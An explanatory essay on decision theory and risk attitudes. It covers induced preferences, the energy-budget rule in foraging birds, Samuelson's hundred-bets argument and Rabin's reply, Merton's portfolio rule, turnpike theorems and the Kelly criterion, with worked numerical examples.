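Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, analysed such rankings with generalised expected utility theory, which drops the independence axiom. In the lease example, her tastes stay the same, but her plan changes when the chance of the bonus crosses one half. Above one half, she ranks lotteries like someone who assigns 10 to the bonus and 0 to its absence. Below one half, she ranks them like someone who assigns 6 and 4. An observer who knew nothing of the lease might therefore conclude that she cared five times as much about the bonus when it was likely as when it was unlikely.

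### Wanting to know early

If the woman has a 60 per cent chance of the bonus, hearing the news before she signs would raise her expected utility from 6 to 7.6. The gain would be largest at a chance of 50 per cent, when she is least sure what to do. It would be zero at 0 or 100 per cent, because there would be no news to hear. A preference for early news is therefore also induced. Early news is never worth less than late news here, because she can ignore it.

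Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, give the example of a promotion that would raise a worker's salary several years from now. If she learns today that she will get it, she can start spending more, by saving less or borrowing. If she spends more without knowing, she may end up in debt. Ergin and Sarver call her wish to know early extrinsic because it comes from what she can do with the information.

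In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a theory that also allows an intrinsic preference. Suppose the same woman has no savings and cannot borrow. Learning about the promotion now cannot change what she spends now, but under their theory she can still want to know. *Temporal von Neumann—Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 2013), first published in 1979, compares "primitive" preferences of this kind with induced ones and shows how an induced preference could produce similar choices.

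To tell the two apart, economists try to remove the practical value of the information. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that even people with standard preferences should want early news about their income, because they can use it to plan. News about consumption that is already settled has no such use, so their laboratory experiment measures how much people would give up to get that news sooner.

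Intrinsic preferences are hard to distinguish from extrinsic ones. A woman who can neither save nor borrow might still buy a sturdier coat if she expects lean years, or begin preparing herself for disappointment. Ergin and Sarver prove that, given certain axioms, any preference for early resolution can be represented as if the person took some unobserved action between the first news and the last. Her choices among lotteries would look the same whether she bought the coat or simply hated suspense. An economist can therefore always propose a practical reason for her preference, but needs evidence beyond these choices to show that the reason exists.

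Ergin and Sarver's example of school admissions suggests where such evidence might come from. Student 1 has priority at school A and student 2 at school B. If student 2 asks for B, student 1 will be sent to A whatever she asks for. If student 2 asks for A, student 1 gets whichever school she ranks first. Student 1 may want to know student 2's request before she submits her own, for at least two possible reasons. Her family may be looking for a house near the school, in which case holding the same admissions round a few months earlier would help. Or she may not want to spend weeks comparing two schools if the choice won't be hers, in which case it would help to let the students choose in turn, but not to hold the round earlier.

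These derivations explain a good deal about how people rank lotteries over income or school places, but only by assuming a complete ranking of lotteries over something else, such as bonuses combined with leases. The woman's utilities of 10, 0, 6 and 4 already include her attitude to risk, and another woman with the same firm and landlord could have different ones. If staying without the bonus gave her a utility of 8 instead of 4, she would sign only when the chance of the bonus was above two thirds.

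### A bird at dusk

A deadline can change an attitude to risk even when every result is known before the next choice. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food by dusk to survive the night and has time for one more meal. One feeder gives 3 units for certain, and the other gives 0 or 6 with equal chances, which is also 3 on average.

| Food in hand | Chance of survival with the sure 3 | Chance of survival with 0 or 6 | Better choice |
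|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | neither helps |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 | gamble |
| 8 | 1 | 1/2 | sure 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | either will do |

With 8 units, the bird should take the sure meal, because that brings it to 11. With 6 units, the sure meal leaves it one unit short, so the gamble is its only chance of getting enough. An observer who recorded only the two feeders would call the bird risk averse in the first case and risk seeking in the second, though its goal is the same in both.

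The bird's best choice depends on the time left as well as the food in hand. If it has 6 units and time for two meals, it can take the sure 3 twice and reach the 12 it needs. If it gambled on the first meal, it would have either 6 or 12 units, and with 6 it would have to gamble again, so its chance of survival would be only three quarters. With 6 units, it should therefore take the sure 3 when two meals are left and gamble when only one is left.

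The bird satisfies the independence axiom, unlike the woman with the lease, because it sees the result of the first meal before it chooses the second. Looking ahead to that choice only changes the value of food in hand. With one meal left, anything below 4 units has a utility of 0, 4 to just under 7 has a utility of a half, and 7 or more has a utility of 1. The bird still maximises expected utility, but its utility function has two steps instead of a curve. Later choices therefore reshape the utility function when they are made after the outcome is known, but can lead to violations of independence when they must be made before then.

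Biologists call the general prediction the energy-budget rule. An animal choosing between two food sources with the same average yield, one constant and one variable, should take the constant one if it expects to meet its requirement and the variable one if it doesn't. In the example, 8 + 3 is above the requirement of 10 and 6 + 3 is below it.

The biologist Thomas Caraco and colleagues made the first direct test in 1980, with yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American songbird. The same individuals preferred the constant reward when they could expect to get enough energy for the day and the variable reward when they could not. A later experiment with dark-eyed juncos found the same switch. It also found that birds whose intake just balanced their daily costs either preferred the constant reward or were indifferent, depending on the averages and variances of the rewards. This is good evidence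 that circumstances affect attitudes to risk, because the same birds chose differently when the experimenters changed their energy budgets.

Later results gave the rule much less support. By 1997 a few experiments had supported it when the amount of food varied, but none had produced the predicted switch when the delay before the food varied, although in theory the rule covers delays too. In 2013 Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the whole record and found that most studies had failed to show the switch and that the share of failures had grown over time. They thought the true share was probably even higher, because journals tend to favour positive results.

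Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that nobody should have expected the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because the reasoning behind them assumed that the birds knew all the probabilities. A bird must learn from experience that one feeder gives 0 or 6, and how it learns may affect its choices more than its reserves do. They would replace the rule's assumptions with realistic models of learning and of how animals perceive quantities. Their objection applies to any derivation from a decision problem, because the problem a theorist writes down can explain an agent's choices only if it resembles the problem as the agent perceives it.

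A more sympathetic response limits the rule's scope. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) proposes a gradual version, in which the rule holds when an animal expects to end the day close to the survival threshold but need not hold when it expects to end far from it. The table shows why this is plausible. A bird with 3 units dies and a bird with 11 survives whichever feeder they visit, so natural selection has little effect on the choice in either case. The gradual version fits many of the awkward findings better, but this is partly to be expected because it makes fewer firm predictions.

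The derivation assumes that the bird's only goal is to survive the night and that the survival threshold is sharp. Suppose instead that a bird that ends the day with 9 units has an 80 per cent chance of living until morning, while one with 6 has a 10 per cent chance and one with 12 is safe. A bird that has 6 units now survives with probability 0.8 if it takes the sure meal and 0.55 if it gambles, so it should take the sure meal. Researchers have debated whether bumble bees minimise the chance of falling short of some requirement or maximise the average rate at which they gain energy. These goals can favour different flowers, and knowing which flowers are available and how much nectar they hold is not enough to tell which goal a bee has.

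### Opportunities in place of curves

People have thresholds too, such as the rent, and some economists think that thresholds and similar constraints could replace curved utility functions in most explanations of risk-taking. Friedman and Sunder (2011) make this proposal in *Risky Curves*, and they developed it with two colleagues in a book of the same title. They distinguish a gamble's gross payoff, which is the stated sum, from its net payoff, which is the eventual change in the gambler's purchasing power. They suggest treating the gambler as risk neutral in net payoff, meaning that she maximises its average. Her apparent attitude to risk then comes from how her circumstances turn gross payoffs into net ones.

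In the simplest case, someone owes $1,000 on a credit card and is charged 2 per cent interest on whatever she doesn't pay this month. Each dollar she has above $1,000 is worth a dollar to her, but each dollar she falls short costs her $1.02. If she has exactly $1,000 and bets $400 of it on a fair coin, she gains $400 or loses $408, an average loss of $4. She will turn the bet down and look risk averse, though she is only trying to have as much money as possible on average.

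Bankruptcy has the opposite effect. Suppose a firm has $100, owes $100, and can invest in a project that is equally likely to gain $50 or lose $60. The project loses $5 on average. But if creditors will bear half of any shortfall, the owners stand to gain $50 or lose $30, an average gain of $10, so they will go ahead. Friedman and Sunder interpret the behavior of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s this way. Deregulation offered them many new gambles while deposit insurance still covered part of their losses.

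Contests can also make a risk-neutral person seek risk. Suppose three people compete for one prize, and each rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A contestant who is sure to score 0.5 has a 25 per cent chance of beating both rivals. If she instead takes an even chance of scoring 0.2 or 0.8, her average score is the same but her chance of winning rises to 34 per cent. Friedman and Sunder suggest that the poor member of a rich family might similarly gamble heavily, since a big win would bring him influence and a big loss would hardly threaten his survival.

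The proposal also offers a different explanation of why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained this with a utility function that curves downwards, then upwards, then downwards again, and they justified the upward stretch by the prospect of rising into a higher social class. Daniel Friedman and Sunder also appeal to that prospect, but they don't need a curved utility function. A family just below the income at which it could move to a neighbourhood with good public schools may be paying for private ones. Part of each extra dollar goes on fees until the family can move, and then the fees stop. An extra dollar is therefore worth more to the family after the move than before it, even if its utility is a straight line in what it has left to spend.

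Part of the case for this approach is that utility curves have predicted behavior poorly. Friedman and Sunder reviewed sixty years of attempts to measure people's utility functions and use them for prediction. In one field experiment, more than a hundred farmers in India chose among eight bets, in which higher average payoffs came with more risk. Their luck in the experiment significantly predicted their choices, but their wealth, schooling, age and caste did not. Measured risk aversion did not predict which farmers would adopt new agricultural techniques, either in this study or in a similar one in the Philippines. In another experiment, people who seemed more risk averse when bidding in an auction tended to seem less risk averse under a second standard procedure. Insurance records show that a typical household acts more cautiously about its home than about its car.

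This evidence counts against the idea that each person has one stable curve across choices, but it is incomplete. Psychologists at the University of Basel (2015) recommended the book and shared some of its scepticism, but noted that it leaves out the most popular measures of risk preference in their field, including self-report questionnaires. Friedman and Sunder also mention work by Nathaniel Wilcox, who recorded 100 risky choices a day from 80 people for three days. He fitted utility functions to two thirds of the choices, and his predictions of the remaining third improved when he adjusted for the range of payoffs. He had not yet shown that these predictions were more accurate than assuming people would keep choosing as they had before.

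Opportunity sets have not passed that test either. Friedman and Sunder say they have examples but no complete theory. Some of the examples make predictions that could fail, such as that homeowners with larger mortgages will carry more life insurance and less optional fire insurance. Others seem too weak to explain why people refuse favourable bets. If the woman with the credit card bill were offered an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100, she should accept, because at 2 per cent interest the loss costs her only $102. The penalty for falling short would have to exceed 10 per cent to explain a refusal. Payday lenders and landlords may impose penalties that large, but a student who refuses a bet of a few dollars in a laboratory usually has no bill that depends on the result. An economist could always suppose some hidden cost, as Stigler and Becker could always suppose a hidden skill,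 but the proposal was attractive mainly because one can observe opportunities. It is easier to defend the more modest claim, in the publisher's summary of the book by Friedman, Isaac and colleagues, that any theory with a curved utility function ought to outperform linear utility with constraints.

In the book, Friedman and colleagues argue that people want money mainly for the goods it buys, and want the goods mainly for comfort and status, and that those wants presumably have biological and psychological causes. Because they see "no natural end to this chain of induction", looking for a person's truly intrinsic utility function seems silly to them. They would ask instead at what level people's risky choices show some regularity.

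In one of their examples, a child with a small allowance buys his favourite action figure first and lesser ones later. Suppose figures cost $10 each and the first three are worth 10, 6 and 3 to him. Then $10 is worth 10, $20 is worth 16 and $30 is worth 19. If he has $20 and can bet $10 of it on a fair coin, the bet is worth 14.5 on average, which is less than 16, so he should keep his $20. Each extra $10 adds less utility only because he buys the best toy first.

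We can derive the curve from the shop only if we also know how the child ranks the toys and that he is willing to average their values. A more timid child with the same favourites might refuse a bet that raised the average, and a bolder one might accept a bet that lowered it. Risk neutrality is itself a preference over lotteries, and Friedman and Sunder assume it for the value of what money buys rather than for money itself. They have reason to hope that people differ less in that preference than in their attitudes to dollars.

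## One bet or many, and a short or a long horizon

A person's answer to a bet can depend on how many times she may take it, even if her bills and deadlines stay the same. In the best-known example, from *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson recalls offering his colleagues at lunch a bet on one coin toss. Each could choose a side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One, a distinguished scholar, refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain. But he said he would play if Samuelson promised to let him make a hundred such bets.

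Each bet gains $50 on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $150. Over a hundred independent bets, the average gain is a hundred times as large, at $5,000, but the standard deviation is only ten times as large, at $1,500, because it grows with the square root of the number of bets. The colleague would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, puts the chance of losing more than $1,000 at 1 in 62,000 and suggests that refusing the series would be unreasonable.

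The colleague appealed to the law of large numbers, but Samuelson thought he had misread it. As the number of bets grows, the average result per bet approaches $50, but the total varies more, and the worst possible loss rises from $100 on one bet to $10,000 on 100 bets. Samuelson suspected that his colleague really wanted to divide one risk into many small ones, which has a different effect from adding more risks of the same size.

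| Offer | Average gain | Standard deviation | Worst loss | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one bet, $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 | 1 in 2 |
| a hundred bets, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| a hundred bets, $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 | 1 in 2,300 |

The same distinction applies to insurers. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles the most it can lose. If it also doubles the number of owners, the most each owner can lose stays the same, and each owner's result becomes more predictable.

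### Samuelson's theorem

The colleague had told Samuelson that he believed in maximising expected utility. Samuelson replied with a theorem showing that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring her to, she must also refuse the series.

The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever wealth she has after ninety-nine bets, she would rather keep it than take the hundredth, so a hundred bets are worse for her than ninety-nine. By the same reasoning, ninety-nine are worse than ninety-eight, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none. Writing W₀ for her present wealth, Wₙ for her wealth after n bets and X for the result of one bet, we can put the argument in symbols. If E[u(w + X)] < u(w) at every wealth w that she might reach, then

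E[u(Wₙ)] < E[u(Wₙ₋₁)] < … < E[u(W₁)] < u(W₀)

The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* illustrates the point with a casino. A casino can lose on a single spin of the roulette wheel and relies on many spins for its profit, but if it would take a hundred $100 bets, it would also take one.

As an example of the theorem, suppose someone's utility function is u(w) = −2^(−w/100), where w is the change from her present wealth. Her utility is now −1. Winning $200 would raise it to −¼ and losing $100 would lower it to −2, so the bet gives her an expected utility of −1.125 and she refuses it. Whatever her starting wealth, each further bet multiplies her expected utility by 1.125, so a hundred bets bring it to about −130,000. One bet is as bad for her as a certain loss of $17, and a hundred are as bad as a certain loss of about $1,700, although they gain $5,000 on average.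 But she would gladly accept a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which are worth about $49 to her.

Her refusal of the long series is an induced preference that follows from her attitude to the single bet. Adding more bets strengthens the refusal but cannot reverse it. So for the colleague's answer to be consistent, he must be willing to accept a single bet at some level of wealth that the series could bring him to.

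### Who would refuse at every level of wealth?

Samuelson's premise must hold over a wide range of wealth, because before the last of a hundred tosses the player could be anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer than when she began. Many common utility functions don't imply refusing the bet at every level of wealth in such a range. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth w accepts the single bet if (w + 200)(w − 100) is greater than w², which is true whenever she has more than $200. With $1,000, she would value the bet as much as a gift of $39.

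If a person with a concave utility function refuses the colleague's bet at every level of wealth, the consequences are drastic for the same reason as in the $110 bet that Cox and Sadiraj discuss, but here the value of money must fall much faster. Each further $200 can be worth at most half as much to her as the $200 before it. All possible gains together then matter less to her than a loss of $200, so she must refuse an even chance of losing $200 or gaining any sum, however large. Rabin gives the example of a $20,000 gain and considers it absurd to refuse that bet.

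Assuming that she refuses only when she is below some level of wealth doesn't help much. Rabin (1999), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, considers someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $300,000. At $290,000, she would have to turn down an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion. This holds even if her utility function is a straight line above $300,000, because the value of an extra dollar must have fallen so far by that level of wealth.

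Samuelson thought the colleague was wrong to ignore a small chance of a large loss in the hundred bets. Rabin replies that a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money is negligible when the likely losses are so modest. It would matter only under a utility function that made a dollar worth 800 quintillion times as much to the colleague if he were $10,000 poorer. For the woman whose utility was −2^(−w/100), for example, nearly all of the expected harm from the hundred bets comes from series with at least eighty losses, which happen about one time in 1.8 billion.

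Rabin has the stronger side of this dispute, and Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, adds figures that support it. Whelan uses power utility, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ = 1. Here γ is relative risk aversion, a measure of caution that stays the same at every level of wealth. A person with $10,001, just enough to cover a hundred losses, would refuse the single bet only if γ were above 48. She would refuse the hundred bets if it were above 8.5, which is far higher than most estimates. Someone with a γ of 20 would therefore accept one bet and refuse a hundred, the reverse of what the colleague wanted. On these figures, the odd part of the colleague's answer is that he refused the single bet.

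Abandoning expected utility theory does not necessarily remove the difficulty, because similar arguments apply to many theories that drop the independence axiom, as Safra and Segal (2006) show in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*. These theories, like the one Rabin criticises, assume that people rank final levels of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj's utility function for gains and losses avoids Rabin's conclusion because it drops that assumption. Rabin favours an explanation of this kind, loss aversion, in which people compare results with what they have now and weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains.

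### When the colleague could be consistent

A person can also refuse one bet and accept two while maximising the expected utility of final wealth. Suppose a man has $50,000, and each dollar above that sum is worth 1 to him, while each dollar below it is worth 2.5. One bet gives him an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100. Its average value to him is ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets give him an even chance of gaining $100, a quarter chance of gaining $400 and a quarter chance of losing $200. Their average value is 50 + 100 − 125 = 25, so he accepts both together. Whelan credits examples like this, with a kink in the utility function, to Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel and to Lars Tyge Nielsen, who published them in the 1980s.

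The man's behavior is consistent with Samuelson's theorem, because he refuses the single bet only when his wealth is within about $33 of the kink. If he found $40 in the street, he would accept the bet. Samuelson had noticed this possibility and called it a quibble, since a little money would move such a person away from the kink. A loss-averse person is harder to move away from it, because her kink shifts to each new level of wealth. Whether she accepts a hundred bets depends on whether she adds up the results before judging them, and there is experimental evidence on this question.

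Whether a long enough series of bets becomes acceptable depends on how quickly the harm of a loss grows with its size. As the number of bets grows, the probability of a large loss falls, but the largest possible loss grows. Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles that Follows a Large Deviation*, compares the rates of these two changes. For the colleague's coin, his condition is met if the harm of a loss grows by a factor of less than about 1.62 with each further $100, and if some gain is worth having. The man with the kink meets it easily, since the harm grows only in proportion to his loss. The woman with the utility function −2^(−w/100) does not, because for her the factor is 2.

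Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that under expected utility theory it is "quite usual" to accept a series of good bets while refusing each one on its own. Such results depend on what happens when wealth falls below zero, since a long series can cost the player more than they own. Whelan excludes such debts, partly because the logarithm and most power functions give no sensible utility for negative wealth, and partly because it is unclear who could enforce the bet.

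For people with logarithmic or power utility, Samuelson's conclusion holds even without his premise. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that if a reasonable person finds each of two independent risks undesirable, she should also find them undesirable together. They called this property proper risk aversion. *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) gives conditions that guarantee it, and logarithmic and power utility functions satisfy them. Someone with such a function who refuses the bet at her present wealth must therefore refuse any number of such bets, even if she would accept one after a few wins.

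Someone who would accept one bet may refuse several. Whelan calculates that a person with γ = 2 who must be able to cover her losses needs $401 to accept one of the colleague's bets, $435 to accept two and $580 to accept five. With $410, she would take one but refuse two, because agreeing to two would commit her to the second toss even if she lost the first, when she would have $310 and want to stop. These calculations show less about her attitude to risk when there are many bets, because the amount she needs is then barely more than the most she could lose. For eleven bets, she needs $1,103 and could lose $1,100.

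Whelan cites a 1996 proof by the economist Christian Gollier that people whose risk aversion falls as they get richer may accept a bet they would refuse on its own if it is part of a sequence they can stop. Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility has $190. One toss would leave her with $390 or $90, which is only as good to her as having about $187 for certain, so she refuses. Now suppose she may take a second toss. If she won the first, she would have $390 and would toss again, because that is as good to her as having about $414. If she lost, she would stop with $90. Starting the sequence is therefore as good to her as having about $193, so she takes the first toss.

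Her utility function and the first toss are the same in both cases, but the policy available to her has changed. Although this may be the most natural way to defend a preference for many bets, it doesn't fit what the colleague said. He asked to make all hundred bets so that the law of large numbers could operate, and someone who stops early gives that up.

Samuelson considered whether his colleague might be following a different rule, choosing whichever option is more likely to leave him better off. The rule favours a hundred bets over none, but it also favours two bets, which have a three-quarters chance of a gain and which the colleague said he would refuse. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose option X is a 51 per cent chance of gaining $10 and a 49 per cent chance of losing $1,000, Y is doing nothing, and Z is a 51 per cent chance of losing $10 and a 49 per cent chance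 of gaining $1,000. X beats Y and Y beats Z, each with a probability of 51 per cent. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X with a probability of 74 per cent. A person who only wants to finish above some fixed sum avoids this circle, because each option can be scored separately by its chance of exceeding that sum.

### Investing for one year or forty

The length of the horizon raises a similar question for savings. The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019) recounts the folk wisdom of the 1960s that young people should hold riskier portfolios because time makes shares less risky. Average returns make this advice tempting. Gollier (2005), in *Optimal portfolio management for individual pension plans*, calculates that at average American returns in the twentieth century, $100 would grow over forty years to $149 in bonds and to an average of $1,497 in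 shares.

Samuelson and Robert Merton, then his student, published companion papers on the problem in August 1969. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, studies an investor with power utility who can move money between a safe asset and a risky one at any moment. Past returns give no information about future ones. Merton finds that the best share of wealth to hold in the risky asset is

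risky share = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ is the expected yearly return on the risky asset, r is the return on the safe one, and σ is the yearly standard deviation of the risky return, which investors call its volatility. If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset on average, with a volatility of 18 per cent, an investor with γ = 3 should put 0.05 / (3 × 0.18²) of her wealth in shares, or about 51 per cent. Neither her wealth nor the time left appears in the formula.

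One can see why by working backwards again. With γ = 3, the utility of final wealth w is −1/(2w²). Suppose she has wealth z and one year to go, and that her portfolio multiplies it by R. Her expected utility is

E[−1/(2z²R²)] = −1/(2z²) × E[1/R²]

She wants the mix of assets that minimizes the average of 1/R², and that mix doesn't depend on z. With that mix, having z with a year to go is worth −1/(2z²) times a constant. This is her original utility function in a different unit, so with two years to go she faces the same problem and chooses the same mix. The same argument works for any number of years.

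A longer horizon makes shares more likely to beat the safe asset. If returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an investor who holds only shares has a 43 per cent chance of doing worse than the safe asset over one year and a 12 per cent chance over forty. But the possible shortfall also grows. In the worst one per cent of cases, she ends at least 32 per cent behind the safe asset after one year and at least 73 per cent behind after forty. For an investor with power utility who can adjust her portfolio every year, these effects balance, so she keeps the same proportion of her wealth in shares throughout.

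The balance depends on her preferences. Gollier notes Jan Mossin's 1968 observation that only power functions (including the logarithm) make the best share independent of the horizon. Merton warns in a footnote that the investor's age will affect her decisions if she values a bequest according to some other type of function. A young investor also has reason to hold more stocks if bad years tend to precede good ones, because stocks then become relatively safer over long periods. She has reason to hold fewer if she is unsure how high average returns are. Horizon independence is therefore a weak derivation, because it needs both a particular family of utility functions and a market in which past returns don't help predict future ones.

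### Wages still to come

The folk wisdom has a better defence that doesn't rely on the law of large numbers. If a young worker's future wages are safe, they are much like a bond that pays out every month, and she should count their present value as part of her wealth. Zvi Bodie, Merton and William Samuelson made this argument in a 1992 paper, adding that someone who can work longer after a bad investment can take more risk.

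Suppose a worker has $100,000 in savings and future wages worth $400,000 today. With the same shares and a γ of 3, she wants 51 per cent of her $500,000 total wealth in the stock market, or about $257,000. That is more than two and a half times her savings, so if she cannot borrow, she should put all her savings in shares. To isolate the effect of the wages, suppose her total wealth stays at $500,000 as she earns and saves her wages.

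| Present value of wages to come | Savings | Target in shares | Target as a share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $257,000 | 257% |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $257,000 | 86% |
| $50,000 | $450,000 | $257,000 | 57% |
| $0 | $500,000 | $257,000 | 51% |

She has wanted the same fraction of her total wealth in shares all along. As she ages, the safe part of that wealth moves from her future wages into her savings account, so she holds a smaller fraction of the account in shares. Someone who looked only at the account would think she had grown more timid.

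The argument works only if she can use her wages to make up for losses. Gollier compares a pension plan with flexible contributions to one in which the worker must commit to every contribution in advance. Suppose she has no savings yet, her future wages are worth $400,000 and her fixed contributions are worth $40,000. If the contributions can't change, a fall in the stock market reduces only her pension, so she should aim to hold 51 per cent of $40,000 in shares, about $21,000. If she can save more after a bad year, she can spread the loss over her spending for the rest of her life. Her target is then 51 per cent of $400,000, about $206,000. Gollier roughly estimates that for real workers, too, the flexible target is about ten times the rigid one.

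But wages are rarely as safe as a bond. A worker who may lose her job bears a risk she cannot insure, and under power utility that risk makes her want fewer shares. Young people have more years of uncertain wages ahead, so this effect works against the folk wisdom. In an extreme case, a stockbroker's future wages might rise and fall exactly as shares do. With $400,000 of such wages and $100,000 in savings, her exposure to the stock market would already be far above her target of $257,000, so she should keep her savings somewhere safe.

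Actual savers do seem to hold fewer shares as they age, though the evidence is mixed. Gollier reports that in June 2000, about 52 per cent of members under 35 at TIAA-CREF, a large American pension provider, had more than three quarters of their plan in shares, compared with about 35 per cent of those over 55. But these age groups had also lived through different markets, and Gollier cites a 2004 study by John Ameriks and Stephen Zeldes that found no clear evidence of a gradual reduction with age after accounting for time effects. Even a clear decline would not show whether savers were counting their future wages, following their advisers or becoming more cautious.

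### Long horizons and turnpikes

An investor whose utility function is not a power function may still behave as if it were, provided the horizon is long enough. Economists have been proving such results, called turnpike theorems, since the late 1960s. They are named after the turnpike, or motorway, because the quickest route for a long journey usually joins one, wherever the journey starts and ends.

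Suppose three investors each have $100,000 and a γ of 3. At the end, one needs at least $100,000, one needs at least $50,000 and one has no minimum. Each has power utility over whatever she has above her minimum. An investor with a minimum should put enough in the safe asset, which pays 2 per cent a year, to grow to that amount, and put 51 per cent of the rest in shares. Guaranteeing $100,000 takes $98,039 with one year to go, but only $55,207 with thirty years to go.

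| Years to go | Best share with no minimum | Minimum of $50,000 | Minimum of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 26% | 1% |
| 10 | 51% | 30% | 9% |
| 30 | 51% | 37% | 23% |
| 60 | 51% | 44% | 36% |
| 100 | 51% | 48% | 44% |

Although the three investors start with very different preferences, they should choose fairly similar portfolios a century from the end, even if they share no view about the long run. With that much time to earn interest, a small sum in the safe asset can grow to cover the minimum an investor needs, so her decision today depends more on what she would do with a large fortune than on what she would do with a small one. If the safe asset paid no interest, the investor who needed $100,000 would have to keep all her money in it at every horizon.

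The theorems describe a limit, and people may not live long enough to come near it. Even with thirty years to save for retirement, the investor who needs $100,000 should hold less than half the proportion of shares that the investor with no minimum holds. If she ignored her minimum because her horizon was long, she would hold too many shares.

Even in the limit, the investors agree only because they have the same γ, which measures how cautious they remain when they are rich. The turnpike theorems do not select a value of γ. With these shares, an investor whose γ is 6 would approach holding 26 per cent of her wealth in them, while one with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would approach 154 per cent, borrowing to do so. A longer horizon would not bring the two closer together. Some writers argue that a long horizon favours γ = 1 because logarithmic utility gives the fastest long-run growth, but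 in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) found in simulations that such an investor could lose 98 per cent of her wealth over 700 favourable bets.

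## Compounding bets and the Kelly rule

In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs published a rule for what fraction of her wealth a bettor should stake when she can reinvest her winnings. Logarithmic utility gets special treatment because a person who has it would always stake the fraction that the Kelly rule gives. But Kelly derived the rule without assuming any utility function. If his derivation also gives a bettor a reason to follow the rule, then compounding alone can justify a particular attitude to risk.

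### How much to stake on the multiplicative coin

A player stakes everything on each toss of the multiplicative coin, which multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. Her average wealth is multiplied by 1.05 each round, but her typical wealth by only about 0.949. After ten rounds, the mean is 1.63 times her starting wealth and the median is 0.59 times. If many people played ten rounds, the luckiest 17 per cent, those with seven or more heads, would hold over two thirds of all the money.

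Now suppose she may stake a fraction f of her wealth and keep the rest. A head multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a tail by 1 − 0.4f. If she starts with V₀ and has W wins and L losses in N rounds, she ends with

V = V₀(1 + 0.5f)^W (1 − 0.4f)^L

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which gives her growth rate per round:

(1/N) ln(V/V₀) = (W/N) ln(1 + 0.5f) + (L/N) ln(1 − 0.4f)

By the law of large numbers, W/N and L/N both approach one half almost surely, meaning with probability one. Her growth rate therefore approaches

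g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

The expression in the last bracket is largest when f = 0.25. With $100 she should stake $25, which leaves her with $112.50 if she wins or $90 if she loses. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth each round, one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.62 per cent a round.

*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives a general formula for the best fraction of wealth to stake. If each dollar staked gains b with probability p and loses a with probability q, the fraction is (bp − aq)/(ab), which here is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. For an even-money bet it is p − q, so the best stake on a coin that lands heads 53 per cent of the time is 6 per cent of wealth.

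| Share of wealth staked | Mean after 10 rounds | Median after 10 rounds | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $106 | $105 | $186 | $159 |
| 25% | $113 | $106 | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | $128 | $100 | $1,181 | $100 |
| 100% | $163 | $59 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

Mean final wealth rises with the stake, but the median is highest when the player stakes 25 per cent of her wealth on each toss. If she regularly stakes more than half, she will typically lose money even though the coin favours her.

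### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) wanted to show why that rate mattered even when nobody was encoding messages. One could use von Neumann's utility theory to assign a value to each kind of error, but Kelly thought this too general to reveal anything about communication. He instead imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the bookmakers hear them. If the wire is right 90 per cent of the time and the bets pay even money, the gambler's wealth grows fastest when he stakes 80 per cent of it on each game. His maximum growth rate equals Shannon's rate for the wire.

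The gambler would have a higher expected wealth if he staked everything, but if he kept doing so he would go broke with probability one. Kelly showed that in an endless game, someone who stakes the growth-maximising fraction will almost surely get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the comparison to rivals who may vary their bets however they like. Almost surely, no rival achieves a higher long-run growth rate, and the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of anyone with an "essentially different" strategy grows without limit. Thorp explains that two strategies are essentially different if the gap between the players' expected log wealth grows faster than the standard deviation of the difference in their log wealth, so that the chance that the Kelly bettor is ahead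 approaches one. A player who stakes everything for ten rounds and then follows Kelly doesn't have an essentially different strategy, though she may remain poorer forever.

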